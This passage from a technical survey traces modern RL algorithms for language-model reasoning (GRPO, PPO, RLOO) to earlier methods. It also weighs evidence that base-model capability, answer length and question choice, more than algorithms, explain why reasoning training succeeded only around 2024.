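Work on images, games and robots had supplied most of the remaining formulas. In *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives* (VIMCO), Mnih and Rezende (2016) drew several samples for each input and compared each one with the others. They were fitting a probability model rather than maximizing a reward, so their method only loosely matches RLOO. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) gave RLOO's exact formula in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*.

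*Self-Critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) uses the score of just one extra caption as its baseline. The model writes this caption by picking the most likely word at every step. For answers scored 1 or 0, this baseline would be cruder than a group mean because it could only be 1 or 0.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced GAE, the method PPO uses to estimate advantages. In that paper, the value model learned from the rewards the policy actually received, which corresponds to λ = 1, and only the policy's advantages used a lower λ. Standard PPO software later used one λ for both. Decoupled GAE, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025 to repair PPO, therefore restored a separation from the original method.

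*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) used many machines to play games with slightly outdated copies of the policy. It corrected for the delay by multiplying each gradient by the importance ratio, up to a cap. CISPO uses the same kind of capped weight, with a group baseline in place of IMPALA's value model. The correction can also be used when rounding makes the sampling and training programs compute different probabilities.

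*Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced dual-clip PPO, which caps the importance ratio of actions with a negative advantage. Standard PPO sets no upper limit on that ratio. DAPO's asymmetric clipping instead lets the ratio rise further for actions with a positive advantage, so the two methods have little in common beyond treating positive and negative advantages differently.

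In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on goals that the robots reached sometimes but not always. Dynamic sampling applies the same idea to questions, though it discards unsuitable ones after sampling and doesn't generate new ones. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argued that training should not treat running out of time as a failure. Overlong filtering is based on the same reasoning.

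| Modern component | Closest ancestor | Date | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a baseline | REINFORCE | 1992 | Exact |
| PPO's advantages | GAE | 2015 | Exact |
| Decoupled GAE | Original GAE method | 2015 | Exact if the value model's λ is 1 |
| Clipped importance ratio | PPO | 2017 | Exact |
| RLOO's baseline | Kool and colleagues | 2019 | Exact (VIMCO, 2016, loose) |
| GRPO's group mean | Kool and colleagues | 2019 | Exact up to a constant (*Neural Symbolic Machines*, 2016, close; self-critical training, 2016, loose) |
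| KL penalty on the reward | Jaques and colleagues | 2017 | Close (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, exact) |
| CISPO's capped weight | IMPALA | 2018 | Close |
| VAPO's imitation term | *Neural Symbolic Machines* | 2016 | Close |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Division by the batch's, in PPO software | 2017 | Loose |
| Asymmetric clipping | Dual-clip PPO | 2019 | Loose |
| Dynamic sampling | Florensa and colleagues | 2017 | Loose |
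| Overlong filtering | Pardo and colleagues | 2017 | Loose |
| GSPO's ratio for a whole answer | None known | | |
| Length-adaptive λ | None known | | |
| Matched precision in sampling and training | None known | | |

Methods known by 2020 exactly match all of PPO and RLOO, and all of GRPO's advantage except division by the standard deviation, which made little difference in Khatri and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without GSPO or a length-adaptive λ, so neither was necessary for reasoning training.

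### Discouraging results in translation

Machine translation was the main testing ground for reinforcement learning on text. The reward was usually BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Wu, Tian and colleagues called the approach effective but unstable, and with careful choices they set a new record on one Chinese–English benchmark. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) was less favourable, describing isolated gains that were difficult to repeat on stronger systems and one project that raised BLEU scores without improving human ratings.

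Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that a trained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words, so sampling seldom returns better ones. REINFORCE then makes those few words still more likely.

They tested this by simulating a single word choice, starting from a real model's probabilities over about 30,700 tokens. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. REINFORCE eventually made the best token the most likely if it started in second place, but had not done so after 100,000 steps if it started in third or fourth. In the real model, when the right token was not already first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

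Their experiment with a full translation system was more damaging. Training with a BLEU-based reward raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, and the score rose to 30.72. A constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, but each update still raises the probability of the output just sampled, which is usually one the model already gave a high probability. The model therefore became more confident, which alone can improve BLEU. When they subtracted a baseline to centre the rewards on zero, the system didn't learn at all.

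Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps when the pretrained language model is already nearly right, although a reader in 2019 could reasonably have drawn the broader conclusion that it helps little. By 2024, base models were close enough to right on many mathematics problems that training could find and reinforce correct solutions.

Translation was also a harder case in one respect, because the simulation assumed exactly one right token at each point, whereas a mathematics problem usually has many valid derivations. A model that is unlikely to choose one particular step can often reach the answer by another route and still earn the reward. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) also tested more settings and reported evidence against the earlier findings. It reported that exploration and reward scaling made an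 important difference.

### Unreliable experiments and unsuitable defaults

Reinforcement learning with neural networks had a poor reputation outside translation too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) warned that even the best published results were rarely easy to reproduce. According to *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they found that the random seed, reward scale and network size had dramatic effects. Two programs implementing the same algorithm could also perform very differently.

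In his essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), Google researcher Alex Irpan described running the same program ten times on a simple task, balancing a pendulum, and changing only the random seed. Three runs failed. He remarked that a 30% failure rate counts as working in this field. At that rate, a team whose first expensive run failed could not tell whether the idea was bad, the program had a bug or the seed was unlucky.

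Two studies from 2020 showed that knowing the formula for PPO was not enough to make it work, because results depended heavily on details that papers often left out. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with the method it had replaced in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, and found that most of PPO's advantage came from small features of its code, such as how it scaled rewards and lowered the learning rate, rather than from clipping. For *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 simulated robots while varying more than 50 design choices. Both studies used control tasks, so their recommended settings may not suit language models.

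λ illustrates this best. OpenAI's PPO software came with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a λ of 0.95. Together these make the advantage depend mostly on the next 17 steps or so, which is reasonable for a robot or a game character that earns rewards often. Ziegler and colleagues changed γ to 1 for language and left λ at its default. With 24 tokens this did no great harm, because the final reward still had a direct weight of 0.31 at the first token, whereas in a long answer that weight all but vanishes.

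Stiennon and colleagues also used λ = 0.95, and they started the value model from a copy of the reward model. Yuan and colleagues later blamed these two choices for PPO's collapse on long reasoning. So the most successful published recipe of 2020 contained both faults, and its success gave other teams a reason to copy them.

A team familiar with *Neural Symbolic Machines* might have avoided using a value model without inventing anything, since REINFORCE with a baseline for each question was already the natural choice for generating programs. But the researchers with that experience worked on question answering with small networks, while experience with PPO and large language models was concentrated at OpenAI. A team would have found little in either group's published work to suggest that the two kinds of experience should be combined, or that answers thousands of tokens long were worth the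 compute.

### John Schulman's view in hindsight

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led the work on both GAE and PPO, thinks a lack of know-how prevented faster progress. In a December 2025 interview, he said a few people with full hindsight could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. He mentioned nanoGPT, a small program, written by one person, that trains a language model on a single machine.

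This claim is about chatbots rather than reasoning models. OpenAI did not train GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, to reason at length with verifiable rewards. A team that had built such a model in 2019 would still have needed to find out whether reinforcement learning could improve its reasoning. The nanoGPT example also supports only a weaker claim, since nanoGPT is known for reproducing GPT-2, which is much less capable than GPT-3.5. The conclusion that the barrier was insight rather than resources is TeamDay's own and goes further than his remark.

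According to daily.dev's summary, Schulman discussed why value functions, also called value models, are currently unpopular in reinforcement learning. TeamDay reports that he expects them to return as models take on longer tasks. He helped make value functions standard, but there is a good argument for his prediction. GRPO can't separate the tokens that decided a result from the rest, and this matters more as tasks get longer.

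## The same algorithms applied to weaker language models

If reasoning training needed a better algorithm, GRPO should have produced large gains as soon as it was introduced, even on the models of early 2024. If it needed better models instead, both GRPO and PPO should have produced only small gains on weaker ones. Several teams trained models on final answers before o1, and later experiments applied the same algorithm to base models of different strengths, so both predictions can be checked.

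### Training on final answers before o1

Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, traces this work to the self-taught reasoner (STaR) of 2022. STaR samples reasoning from a model, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. Lambert says this approximates the policy gradient. It is close to REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. VinePPO, from 2024, came closer to the later recipe, using a form of PPO with binary rewards for correct answers on GSM8K and MATH. Other projects rewarded models for code that ran correctly or for proofs that passed a checker.

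Chen, Li and Niu (2025), in *rSIM*, credit another 2024 method, ReFT, with pioneering the use of reinforcement learning to fine-tune models for reasoning. They also cite Havrilla and colleagues, who observed in 2024 that models struggle to explore solutions beyond their existing abilities.

According to Lambert, the early methods either did not scale to the level of R1 or improved mathematics and code while weakening the model's other abilities. Rewarding a language model for correct final answers was familiar by 2024, but the results were modest. These results don't show whether the teams would have done better with GRPO. The closest evidence is DeepSeek's own first use of GRPO.

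### GRPO eleven months before R1

The GRPO run that Shao and colleagues described in February 2024 was the last of several training stages. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on code. They trained it on another 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages, then on worked solutions, and finally with GRPO on about 144,000 questions.

| Stage | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Gain on MATH |
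|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 29.0 | 12.5 | |
| + mathematical pretraining | 64.2 | 36.2 | +23.7 |
| + worked solutions | 82.9 | 46.8 | +10.6 |
| + GRPO | 88.2 | 51.7 | +4.9 |

GRPO contributed about an eighth of the total gain on MATH. Prompts may have differed between stages, so the exact shares are uncertain, but pretraining clearly contributed the most.

Shao and colleagues also examined how GRPO had improved the model. They sampled many answers to each question and computed two scores. One counts a question as solved if the most common answer is right, and the other if any answer is right. GRPO raised the first score but not the second. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The most common answer is usually wrong, but at least one of 64 attempts is almost certain to be right. If training raises the success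 rate to 60%, the most common answer becomes right and the second score hardly changes. Shao and colleagues concluded that GRPO had made correct answers more frequent without improving the model's fundamental abilities. They suspected that their choice of questions and their simple sampling method were partly responsible.

R1-Zero used the same advantage formula as *DeepSeekMath*, and at least eight of the eleven people who wrote that paper were core contributors to R1, but much else had changed.

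| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion (37 billion active) |
| Worked solutions before reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Reward | Learned reward model | Fixed rules |
| Longest answer (tokens) | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Updates per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |

This shows that GRPO was not enough to produce a reasoning model. It doesn't show that GRPO was unnecessary, because other requirements may not have been met yet. The evidence that it was unnecessary comes from the runs that succeeded with PPO or Kimi's algorithm. Together, these findings mean that the introduction of GRPO cannot explain the timing of the breakthrough.

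DeepSeek's most notable later change to GRPO was to widen the clipping range, but clipping never took effect in the 2024 run, so it cannot have limited that run's results. The KL penalty is a more plausible cause, since it was forty times stronger in 2024 and Hu and colleagues found that such a penalty slowed training. But weakening the penalty only requires changing one number, and REINFORCE never had it.

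### Base models that failed to improve

DeepSeek's early attempts at R1 give a more direct comparison, because the same team had the same goal. According to a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra length to reason more accurately. The team then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters and saw substantial gains. It recommends using sufficiently large models when testing reinforcement learning from a base model.

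The failure was specific to hard problems. DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO also used a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and training on MATH questions worked with both algorithms. Whether or not this was the same model, reinforcement learning could work on MATH at this size and still fail on AIME.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports a successful experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, so size is not the whole explanation. The team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates.

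| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | not reported |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 22.3 | 18.1 |

The comparison is with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version rather than the base model, so it does not isolate the gain from reinforcement learning. But the lead is about 14 points on both years' contests, so luck is unlikely to explain it. A small model with enough mathematical training can therefore succeed where another model of the same size fails.

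DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not contain answers from a reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen2.5 both appeared after o1's announcement, so their later successes might have depended on text written by OpenAI's reasoning models. The Qwen2-Math result shows that such text wasn't essential, though it may have helped.

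### What small models can do when shown how

A model that fails to learn long reasoning through reinforcement learning may be too small for it, or may be capable of it but never discover it. DeepSeek's experiments with distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, help separate these possibilities. The team fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1 and used no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports AIME 2024 scores of 28.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 55.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 50.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

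Models of this size can therefore carry out long reasoning, but many of them cannot discover it by sampling from their own initial behavior. Qwen2.5-32B reached 72.6% by imitating a reasoning model, compared with 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A team in 2021 had no reasoning model to imitate, so it would have had to write long solutions by hand, including the false starts and corrections that published solutions leave out.

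Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH. Before and after training, they searched the models' answers for keywords associated with nine strategies, such as self-reflection, breaking a problem into parts and checking a result. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models already used some of these strategies, and training made them use these more often and answer more accurately. The 0.5-billion-parameter models used none and improved little. During training of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the reward rose to about 0.3 and then fell abruptly to zero.

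The training settings may explain part of that collapse. The smallest models had a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, four times that of the 7-billion-parameter models and nearly seven times R1-Zero's. Carrino and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, and its average score rose by almost six points, though that model was instruction-tuned. Hu and colleagues trained a model of the same size with PPO, and its reward grew, but it reached only 1.0% on AIME. The collapse is therefore avoidable, but small gains on hard problems seem typical of models this size.

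The strategy counts show only a correlation, since larger models differ in many ways besides the words they use. In a second experiment, which gives more direct evidence of causation, Chen and colleagues added a small "planner" model that picks one of the nine strategies before each reasoning step and inserts it into the text. They trained the planner and the reasoning model together with an objective modelled on GRPO's. Ordinary GRPO training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model did not converge. With a planner of the same size, the model reached 57.0% on MATH, up from 30.6% with simple prompting.

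This experiment kept the group advantages but gave the model strategies it would not have produced itself. The result fits the view that weak models lack useful behaviour to reinforce. But the planner also doubled the number of parameters and received its own rewards, so the strategies may not account for all of the improvement.

### Does training only select what the model already knows?

Some researchers go further and argue that reinforcement learning adds no reasoning ability. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared three Qwen base models with four versions trained from them by reinforcement learning, three with GRPO and one with PPO. They generated answers with each base model and checked at every token which continuation the trained version would have preferred.

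The base and trained models agreed on 96–99% of tokens. Where they disagreed, the trained model's preferred token was nearly always among the base model's five most likely, with an average rank of about two. Tokens outside those five made up 0.01% to 0.12% of all tokens. The disagreements clustered where the base model's predictions were uncertain, with entropy 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. The pattern was the same for GRPO and PPO, which is further evidence that the choice between them matters little.

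Akgül and colleagues then had the base model write answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which they take as proof that these few tokens cause the whole improvement. But the exact match was guaranteed, because both models always chose their most likely token, so replacing every token that differed produces the trained model's answer. The experiment is informative because it took so few replacements.

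Even if training changes only a few tokens, the base model may be very unlikely to produce the same response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a 2% disagreement rate means 20 changed tokens. If the base model gives each of those tokens a 20% chance, it makes all 20 choices together about once in $10^{14}$ attempts. This doesn't show that the base model would fail, because other routes may lead to the same final answer.

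Tests that sample many complete answers are stronger evidence for the selection view. Besides the result from Shao and colleagues, Akgül and colleagues cite Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models overtake their trained versions when each gets enough attempts at a problem and only one has to be correct. They also cite a proof by Davis and Recht (2025) that the popular algorithms, given rewards of 1 and 0, all perform gradient ascent on some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, such as $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for GRPO. Such training helps only if the model already succeeds at a reasonable rate.

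An improved algorithm is a poor substitute for an improved base model because weaker models need many more attempts to produce a correct answer. A model that solves a question 0.1% of the time needs about 150 times as many attempts per success as one that solves it 15.6% of the time, which is DeepSeek-V3-Base's success rate. An algorithm that learned twice as much from each answer would reduce that gap only by a factor of two.

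### A cheaper replacement for reinforcement learning

If training mostly selects among options the model already has, a simpler procedure should be enough. Akgül and colleagues propose one called ReasonMaxxer. They have the base model answer each of 150 questions 20 times and keep 50 questions that received both right and wrong answers. They calculate each answer's advantage as GRPO does. Where the base model was uncertain about the next token, training makes tokens from right answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely. Everywhere else, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights and passes over the 1,000 answers once.

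The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, as measured by Akgül and colleagues.

| Base model | Untrained (%) | SimpleRL-Zoo, GRPO (%) | Open-Reasoner-Zero, PPO (%) | ReasonMaxxer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 | 24.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 41.0 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 40.9 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.6 | 5.5 | not tested | 8.9 |

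For the 32-billion-parameter model, they put ReasonMaxxer's cost at $25 and estimate Open-Reasoner-Zero's at $103,000.

The ReasonMaxxer paper describes its method as free of reinforcement learning, but the method multiplies GRPO's advantages by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own sampled tokens. Its first update is therefore REINFORCE with a group baseline, restricted to selected tokens and with a penalty on the rest. Unlike GRPO, ReasonMaxxer doesn't keep sampling new answers as the model changes. Training without the wrong answers reduced the smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.2% to 39.8%, so the negative advantages still mattered.

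A bigger problem is that the models score far below their published results. In these tests, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B gets 6.7% on AIME 2024 and 64.6% on MATH-500, while Hu and colleagues reported 48.1% and 92.2%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers gets 43.6% on MATH-500, and ReasonMaxxer raises it to 66.2%, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports 83.9% for the same model without any further training. Something in the evaluation lowered the scores of models that reason at length, possibly a tight limit on answer length. The comparison may show that ReasonMaxxer matches reinforcement learning on short answers, but it is not good evidence that a $25 procedure can produce a reasoning model.

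The Mistral row needs the same caution. Mistral-7B, which dates from 2023, did not improve under GRPO. The untrained model scores 7.0% on GSM8K here, but Shao and colleagues measured 40.3% with worked examples in the prompt. The model could do much more arithmetic than this test detected, so its failure to improve is weak evidence that this older model lacked abilities for GRPO to reinforce.

### Four explanations for the earlier disappointments

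Lambert says that reasoning training needed "a capability floor", which models began to reach around 2024. He bases this on several sources, not a single experiment. DeepSeek's failures with smaller models support the idea, but results from Qwen2-Math-7B suggest that the floor depends on what a model has learned rather than its size alone. Lambert also reports a finding from MiMo, a reasoning model by the Chinese company Xiaomi, that the share of mathematics and code in the pretraining data limits how much reinforcement learning can improve a model.

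It is harder to say when models first reached this floor. Shao and colleagues report that Google's Minerva, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022 with extra mathematical training, scored 33.6% on MATH, compared with 36.2% for their own base model. So at least one company already had a model that could have supplied plenty of correct answers to competition problems for training to reinforce. This suggests Google could have expected gains like DeepSeekMath's. Whether it could have gone further depends on the other explanations.

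The most obvious limitation of weaker models is their short answers. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens and solved 61.8%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. GPT-4o used 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. DeepSeekMath's limit of 1,024 tokens would have cut off a typical R1 answer less than an eighth of the way through. Sampling more short answers doesn't make up for this, since a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Lambert calls models that can handle long texts a prerequisite for advanced reasoning. GPT-2 could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, including the question, so no algorithm could have trained it to reason at R1's length in a single text.

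But a higher length limit helps only a model that can make use of the extra length. DeepSeek's 7- and 16-billion-parameter models wrote longer answers but filled them with repetition. The length limit and the quality of the base model were therefore separate obstacles, and a team that removed only one could easily have concluded that reasoning training didn't work.

Too little training is a less likely explanation for DeepSeekMath. A single pass over its 144,000 questions, with 64 answers each, produces 9.2 million answers, compared with 5.3 million in R1-Zero's whole run. R1-Zero processed more text, but this is again because its answers were much longer. Insufficient training is a more plausible explanation for projects with smaller budgets.

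Some questions are too easy for a model to learn much from them. DeepSeekMath's model already solved 82.9% of GSM8K before GRPO, so it had little left to learn from school arithmetic. Questions can also be too hard. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model whose input describes two chains of linked points and a starting point on one of them. The model must name the end of that chain, and the reward depends only on its final answer. It can write down intermediate points first, and the efficient solution is to follow the links one by one.

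They prove that the policy gradient finds this solution in a reasonable time if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The model then also handles longer chains than it trained on. Without such examples, its behaviour barely changes even after training for a time exponential in the chain's length. The likely reason is that a single correct step settles the result near the end of a chain, while a model that wanders at random from a distant starting point reaches one end or the other almost by chance, so the reward carries little information about its first step.

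The proof covers a one-layer network on an artificial task, although Ran-Milo and colleagues report supporting experiments with Qwen models on mathematics. It suggests that a weak model might improve through reinforcement learning if training began with questions it could sometimes solve. The minimum ability needed would then depend partly on the choice of questions. *Neural Symbolic Machines* used a similar approach in 2016 by starting with shorter programs.

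These explanations are hard to separate because the base model, the length limit and the questions usually changed together. A cleaner test would apply the full modern training recipe to a model from 2020 to 2022, with a longer context where possible and questions matched to the model's ability. The oldest model in the controlled comparisons above is Mistral-7B, so they are stronger evidence of a capability floor for recent small models than of where that floor would fall among models from 2020.
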